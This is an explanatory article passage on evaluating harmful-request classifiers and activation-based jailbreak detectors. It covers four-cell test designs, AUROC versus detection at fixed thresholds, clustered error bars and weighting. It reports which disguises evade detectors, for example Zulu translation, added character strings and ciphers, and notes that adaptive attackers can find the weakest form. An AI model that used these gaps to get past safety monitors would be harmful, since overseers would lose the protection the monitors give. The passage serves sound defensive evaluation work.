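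Schwarz's experiment carries a similar risk. A compressed version of Qwen 2.5 32B wrote the candidates for the 70 main pairs, and the uncompressed version is one of the five models whose probes Schwarz tested. Schwarz lists this as a possible influence of unknown size.

In a four-cell test, the effect of who wrote the text can be mistaken for content shift. People may already have written plenty of fraud and harassment requests, while researchers may need a language model to generate requests about protected animals. If protected animals are the unseen harm type, that type is also the only one with machine-written text. To prevent this, each harm type should have the same mix of human-written and machine-written text. Waibl and colleagues aimed for 30% handwritten, 40% from existing datasets and 30% synthetic in every harm type, although two types needed a larger synthetic share because the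 existing datasets had too few suitable examples.

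## How should the results be scored?

A four-cell test produces four detection rates and four false-positive rates, and averaging them can give two very different classifiers the same score. The numbers for classifiers A and B below are invented.

### Two classifiers with the same score

Classifier A detects 70% of harmful requests of unseen types and 60% of harmful requests in unseen forms. Classifier B detects 40% and 67.5%. In a test where 20% of the harmful texts are new types and 80% are new forms, they tie:

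A: 0.2 × 70 + 0.8 × 60 = 62%

B: 0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 67.5 = 62%

A is much better for a company that expects new types of harm, but the overall scores don't show this because both are 62%. The tie also depends on the share of texts that contain new types of harm. A would lead by 65% to 54% if half of the texts did, and B would lead by 65% to 61% if only a tenth did.

A's detection rates in all four cells are:

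| | Seen forms | Unseen forms |
|---|---|---|
| **Seen harm types** | 95% | 60% |
| **Unseen harm types** | 70% | 30% |

New harm types cost A 95 − 70 = 25 points, and new forms cost it 95 − 60 = 35 points. If the two losses simply added up, A would detect 95 − 25 − 35 = 35% of the requests that are new in both ways. It detects 30%. The difference between the actual and the predicted rate is the interaction:

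interaction = 30 − 35 = −5 points

A negative interaction means that the two shifts together reduce performance more than the separate losses predict. For example, A might recognise enough words in a badly garbled text to identify fraud, a familiar type of harm, but not enough to identify a parrot sale.

The interaction depends on the scale, however. Suppose each shift removes a fixed share of the detections instead of a fixed number of points. A keeps 70/95 of its detections on new types and 60/95 on new forms, so the prediction for both together is 95 × 70/95 × 60/95 ≈ 44%, and the interaction is −14 points. Logistic regression uses the log-odds scale, log(p / (1 − p)). On that scale the prediction is about 16%, and A does 14 points better than predicted. A report should therefore give all four rates and name the scale. Points are the easiest to read, but when the losses are large they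 can predict a rate below zero. For example, a classifier that starts at 95% and loses 50 points to one shift and 60 to the other has a predicted rate of −15%.

### When the threshold is the problem

A's 35-point loss on new forms could mean that its scores don't separate harmful from harmless texts in those forms, or only that the scores have moved relative to the threshold.

In an extreme case, a classifier could have a perfect AUROC of 1 on encoded text and still detect none of the harmful texts. This would happen if it flagged only texts scoring above 0.5, while every encoded harmful text scored 0.4 and every encoded harmless one scored 0.05. The harmful texts would all outrank the harmless ones, but none would be flagged. A threshold of 0.3 would separate the two groups, but the operator may not be able to use it because the same threshold applies to ordinary traffic. If 10% of plain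 harmless texts score between 0.3 and 0.5, the lower threshold would flag those too.

A detector can have a high AUROC and still miss most disguised prompts at a given threshold. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested four detectors that use a chat model's internal computations, on four chat models and 12 families of disguised prompts. One detector, MTK, compares a prompt's activations with those of 1,600 reference prompts. On Llama 2, its AUROC for prompts translated into Zulu was 0.902, but it detected only 3.4% of them at a threshold that flagged about 5% of real users' harmless prompts. For prompts with an added string of characters, the AUROC was 0.942 and the detection rate was 11.4%. Loosening the threshold to flag 7.6% of harmless prompts instead of 5.4% would have detected all of the prompts with added strings, so most of them must have scored just below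 the original threshold.

AUROC can hide such failures because it averages the detection rate over every possible false-positive rate from 0 to 100%. The range below 1% makes up only a hundredth of that average, so a classifier that catches nothing there can still have an AUROC of 0.99. On Llama 3, MTK had a higher average AUROC than a linear probe, 0.962 against 0.938. But with thresholds set for 1% false positives, MTK detected 17.4% of the disguised prompts, while the probe detected 41.6%.

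The detection rate at a single low false-positive rate can be noisy. With 300 harmless texts, a 1% rate means three false alarms, so the scores of a few unusual texts determine the threshold. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues consider this measure too noisy and ordinary AUROC unreliable at low false-positive rates. As a compromise, they use an AUROC on a logarithmic scale that covers false-positive rates from 0.1% to 10%, which gives the range from 0.1% to 1% as much weight as the range from 1% to 10%. This works well for comparing classifiers, but an operator can't use it to determine how many harmful requests will get through.

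Which measure to report depends on the question:

- **What would happen in use?** Report the detection and false-positive rates at the threshold chosen on the validation set. For generalists that answer only yes or no, these are the only rates available.
- **Which of several classifiers is better?** Their scores may be on different scales, so give each a threshold with the same false-positive rate, and say which harmless texts set it.
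- **Can the scores tell harmful from harmless texts in a new form?** Report the AUROC on harmful and harmless texts in that form alone.
- **Why did the classifier miss harmful texts?** Report both AUROC and detection. If both are low, moving the threshold won't help much. If only detection is low, it might.

The added-string prompts illustrate the last case. On Llama 3, at the 5% threshold, the linear probe detected none of them and MTK detected 0.2%. But MTK's AUROC was 0.918, while the probe's was 0.586, little better than chance. Retuning the threshold might make MTK effective on these prompts, but the probe would need different training data or a different design.

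### False positives on unfamiliar harmless text

A false-positive rate depends on both the threshold and the harmless texts used to measure it. Tehabsim and colleagues set MTK's threshold to flag 5% of prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. The same threshold flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of the harmless prompts in ToxicChat, which come from real users. On Llama 2, MTK detected an average of 96.5% of disguised prompts with the Dolly threshold, but only 57.0% with a threshold set on ToxicChat. Much of the higher detection rate therefore came from using a threshold that would have flagged nearly a quarter of real users' harmless prompts.

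Thresholds based on samples of 200 ToxicChat prompts produced fewer false positives on real users' prompts than the threshold based on 200 Dolly prompts, so the small sample size doesn't explain the difference.

A new format can cause the same problem. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026), a study of text-similarity guardrails for AI agents, set thresholds that flagged none of 192 harmless replies for either of two models. On replies to new request templates with new source formats, the same thresholds flagged 7.8% for one model and 35.9% for the other. Templates and formats changed together, so the study doesn't show which caused the increase.

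Evaluations should report a separate false-positive rate for harmless text in each new form, because an overall rate can hide a very high rate on one form. Suppose a classifier flags every ciphered text and 2% of harmless plain texts, and 1% of harmless traffic is in cipher. Its overall false-positive rate is 0.99 × 2% + 0.01 × 100% ≈ 3%, which looks acceptable. Its detection rate on harmful ciphered texts is 100%, even though it doesn't distinguish them from harmless ones. Sangfor's guard model had a milder version of this problem with role-play prompts.

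A rate of zero should also be reported with its sample size. Waibl and colleagues point out that zero false positives among 300 harmless prompts is consistent with a true rate of up to 1.3%. On a service with a million harmless messages a day, that could mean up to 13,000 false alarms daily. Running the same 300 prompts again wouldn't narrow the range, because the uncertainty comes from the choice of prompts.

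### A thousand texts from a hundred requests

Suppose that a tester writes 100 harmful base requests in ten forms each, and a classifier detects 60% of the resulting 1,000 texts. The standard formula for a 95% margin of error gives

1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 1,000) ≈ 3 points

This formula assumes 1,000 independent tests. But a classifier that recognises a request in one form is more likely to recognise it in another, so the ten results for each request are correlated. Survey researchers correct for this with the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, applies to AI evaluation. For m texts per request and a correlation of ρ between them, it is

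design effect = 1 + ρ × (m − 1)

If ρ is 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 0.5 × 9 = 5.5. The 1,000 texts contain about as much information as 1,000 / 5.5 ≈ 182 independent ones, and the margin of error grows from 3 percentage points to about 7.

Adding more forms of each request hardly increases the effective number of texts. Writing each request in 20 forms instead of ten would double the total but raise the effective number only from 182 to 190. Using 200 requests in five forms each would keep the total at 1,000 and raise the effective number to 333.

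Using the same requests in every form is still a good idea, because it makes comparisons between forms more precise. Suppose a classifier detects about 60% of 100 requests in each of two forms. The margin of error on the difference is about 14 percentage points if the two sets of requests are unrelated, but about 10 if the requests are the same and the results in the two forms have a correlation of 0.5.

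Waibl and colleagues estimated design effects for two of their datasets. Their own disguised set has up to nine versions of each request and a median design effect of 1.8, which implies a correlation of only about 0.1 by the formula above. The second set, built with an attack tool called BET, has ten harmful base requests, each in as many as 843 versions. Its design effect is about 53, so its harmful prompts, at most 8,430 of them, count as roughly 160 independent tests or fewer. After correcting for shared requests, two of ten differences between leading systems on the benchmark were no longer statistically significant, including gpt-oss-120b's 1.3-point lead over Gemini 2.5 Flash.

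A tester doesn't have to guess the correlation. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors, which estimate its effect from the results:

SE²(clustered) = SE²(independent) + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

Here n is the number of texts, s is 1 for a detected text and 0 for a missed one, and s̄ is the average of s. The sum covers every ordered pair of different texts from the same request. If a classifier tends to catch or miss all versions of a request, most of the products are positive and the standard error grows. If the results are unrelated, the products roughly cancel, leaving approximately the ordinary standard error.

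Resampling by base request, a form of bootstrap, gives similar information and also works for measures such as AUROC:

1. Draw 100 base requests at random from the 100 in the test, putting each one back after drawing it. Some will appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Include every version of each request drawn, along with its harmless partner's versions.
3. Recalculate the score.
4. Repeat this, say, 2,000 times. The range that contains the middle 95% of the scores is the interval to report.

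Drawing the 1,000 texts separately would break up the groups and bring back the misleading margin of 3 points. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, resamples whole groups for this reason. To compare two classifiers, a tester should use the same draws for both and calculate the difference between their scores each time.

With few base requests, clustered standard errors tend to be too small. *GYROval* cites a rule of thumb of at least about 50 groups, and BET has only ten base requests. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against using intervals based on the central limit theorem for tests with fewer than a few hundred items, even when the intervals account for grouping. For grouped questions, it instead suggests a Bayesian model that estimates how much performance varies between groups.

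The interaction is harder to estimate than any single rate because it combines the errors of four rates. The worked design in the previous section had 600, 400, 300 and 200 harmful texts in its four cells. With A's detection rates, the margin of error on the interaction would be about 10 points even under the optimistic assumption that the texts are independent, so A's interaction of −5 points could easily be due to chance.

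These intervals don't show how much the results would change with different training data. Tehabsim and colleagues redrew MTK's reference prompts many times while keeping the test prompts fixed. On Mistral, detection of the added-string prompts ranged from 0% to 100% across draws. They also ran the released software with 50 random seeds, which changed the reference prompts and some other settings. The seeds that MTK's developers had chosen gave the highest average AUROC for three chat models and the second highest for the fourth. Tehabsim and colleagues draw no conclusion about why the developers chose those seeds, but they recommend reporting results for several draws.

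### How many harm types are enough?

Each held-out harm type is a single observation in an estimate of how well a classifier detects new types of harm in general. Testing more requests about parrot sales makes the estimated detection rate for parrot sales more precise, but the extra requests don't show how well the classifier would detect another unfamiliar harm.

If detection rates on unseen types vary with a standard deviation of 20 points, an average over six held-out types would have a 95% margin of error of about 21 points, even with unlimited requests per type. An average over 30 types would have a margin of about 7 points. With only two types, the usual 95% interval would be wider than the full 0–100% scale. This is a good reason to rotate the held-out types, as in the worked design.

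A tester can only hold out harms that someone has already named and collected examples of, so the held-out types are not a random sample of future ones. These margins also depend on that assumption of random sampling. A careful report would therefore say that a classifier "detected 70% of requests about copyright and animal trade when trained without them", not that it "detects 70% of new harms". The four-topic experiment with the guard model LEG supports the narrower kind of claim.

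The same limit applies to input forms. Tehabsim and colleagues note that their bootstrap intervals cover uncertainty within the 12 families they tested and not performance on unseen families.

### Averages and worst cases

An average over forms is more stable than any single result, and it estimates how a classifier would do if every form were equally common. But a classifier with a high average can still do badly on some forms. In the CIFR benchmark, for example, the prompted Claude monitor's detection rate averages about 90% across the seven ciphers but is only 45.8% on the worst one.

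Averages can also make the effect of a shift look smaller than it is. Fomin compared accuracy on each dataset's test set when that dataset was included in training and when it was left out. The difference ranged from 1.2 to 25.4 points across six datasets. Some collections of harmless prompts are so easy that probes score close to 100% on them even without training on them. Including these collections pulls the average difference towards zero.

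An average can rise while most of its parts get worse. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced some of MTK's reference prompts with examples of the added-string disguise. On Llama 3, this raised detection of that disguise from 0.2% to 100% but lowered the average for the other 11 families from 78.5% to 72.7%. The average over all 12 still rose, from 72% to 75%. On Mistral, the same replacement lowered the average for the other 11 from 47.2% to 9.5% and didn't improve detection of the added strings.

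The worst-case score, the lowest detection rate on any form, exposes such gaps. It matters most when users can choose the form, since someone who finds the weak one can keep using it. However, the lowest of several noisy results tends to be lower than the true minimum. In the example with 100 requests in ten forms, if the true detection rate were 60% for every form, the lowest of the ten measured rates would still average about 55%. Testing more forms would lower it further, so a more thorough test would make the classifier look worse.

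Testing the weakest form again with new requests removes this bias. Ignoring very small groups also helps. When Tehabsim and colleagues counted families with high AUROC but low detection, they included only those with at least 50 prompts. They still found at least one such family in 11 of their 16 combinations of detector and chat model. The average and the worst case are useful alongside the full list of results, but neither can replace it.

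### Equal weights or real traffic

An average across forms or harm types needs weights. Equal weights treat each one as equally important. Traffic weights count each one by how often it occurs in real use.

Weighting each type of input by its share of traffic suits an operator who wants to predict the number of errors. If 99% of harmless messages are plain text, most false alarms will depend on the false-positive rate for plain text, and a high rate on ASCII art may not matter much. The case for equal weights is that new harms and new forms are rare at first, so traffic weights would give them almost no influence and the score would mostly measure performance on familiar inputs.

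Harmful traffic is also hard to measure. An operator's records mostly contain the harmful messages that its classifier caught, so the forms it misses look rarer than they are. If users discover that one of these forms gets past the classifier, its share will grow and weights based on past traffic will be wrong. Harmless traffic has fewer of these problems, so it makes sense to weight false positives by traffic and report detection separately for each harm type and form.

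Kramár and colleagues used their judgement to set the weights in their overall error score for Gemini probes: 50 for the false-positive rate on ordinary traffic, 5 for the miss rate, and 2 for the false-positive rate on harmless cybersecurity questions. They explain that attacks are very rare and that ordinary users should almost never trigger the probe, while occasional false alarms on security questions are acceptable.

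The choice of weights can reverse a ranking. The table compares two of their probes, with all figures in per cent. One is the standard attention probe from the previous section. The other is a linear probe that uses the highest value of a running average of its token scores.

| | Attention probe | Running-average probe |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks missed in long prompts | 87.9 | 1.7 |
| False positives on ordinary long prompts | 0.0 | 13.6 |
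| Weighted error | 3.5 | 8.6 |
| Plain average of all nine error rates | 21.5 | 15.8 |

The attention probe scores much better with the published weights, although it misses most attacks in long prompts. The running-average probe scores better with equal weights, but it would flag more than one in eight ordinary long prompts. Kramár and colleagues also used their weights to choose the thresholds, so equal weights would have led to different thresholds and perhaps a different gap. An operator would see both problems in the separate error rates, but not in either overall score.

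### Attackers who adapt

A fixed test measures detection on a list of forms that someone chose in advance. An attacker can try forms that aren't on the list and keep whichever works. If T is the set of tested forms and U is the larger set available to the attacker, then

lowest detection rate over U ≤ lowest detection rate over T

because U contains every form in T. Apart from sampling error, the worst score in a fixed test is therefore an upper limit on detection against an attacker who finds the weakest form. Adding more forms can lower this limit but can't provide a guaranteed minimum. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, found that a probe with an AUROC of 0.93 on ordinary harmful and harmless prompts blocked none of the prompts adapted to defeat it.

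Fixed tests are still useful for security because they can provide information that adaptive tests can't. In an adaptive test, each classifier faces different inputs and an attacker may change several things at once, so the result shows that a classifier can fail but not necessarily why. A four-cell test changes one thing at a time, and developers can repeat it with the same inputs after retraining to check whether a particular weakness is gone. Fomin therefore describes tests of distribution shift and tests with adaptive attackers as complementary checks before deployment.

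A poor result on a fixed test is also informative, because an attacker doesn't need to invent new disguises if a detector misses publicly known ones. Tehabsim and colleagues found large gaps using only published jailbreaks, without trying to adapt them to the detectors.

A good result is harder to interpret, even when the only aim is to compare classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probes compared well with separate classifiers on a fixed test, which included prompts that human attackers had written to defeat other systems. They caution that probes might compare less well under direct attack, partly because a probe is built into the model the attacker is already trying to manipulate. Adaptive testing could therefore change the ranking of the classifiers as well as lower their scores.
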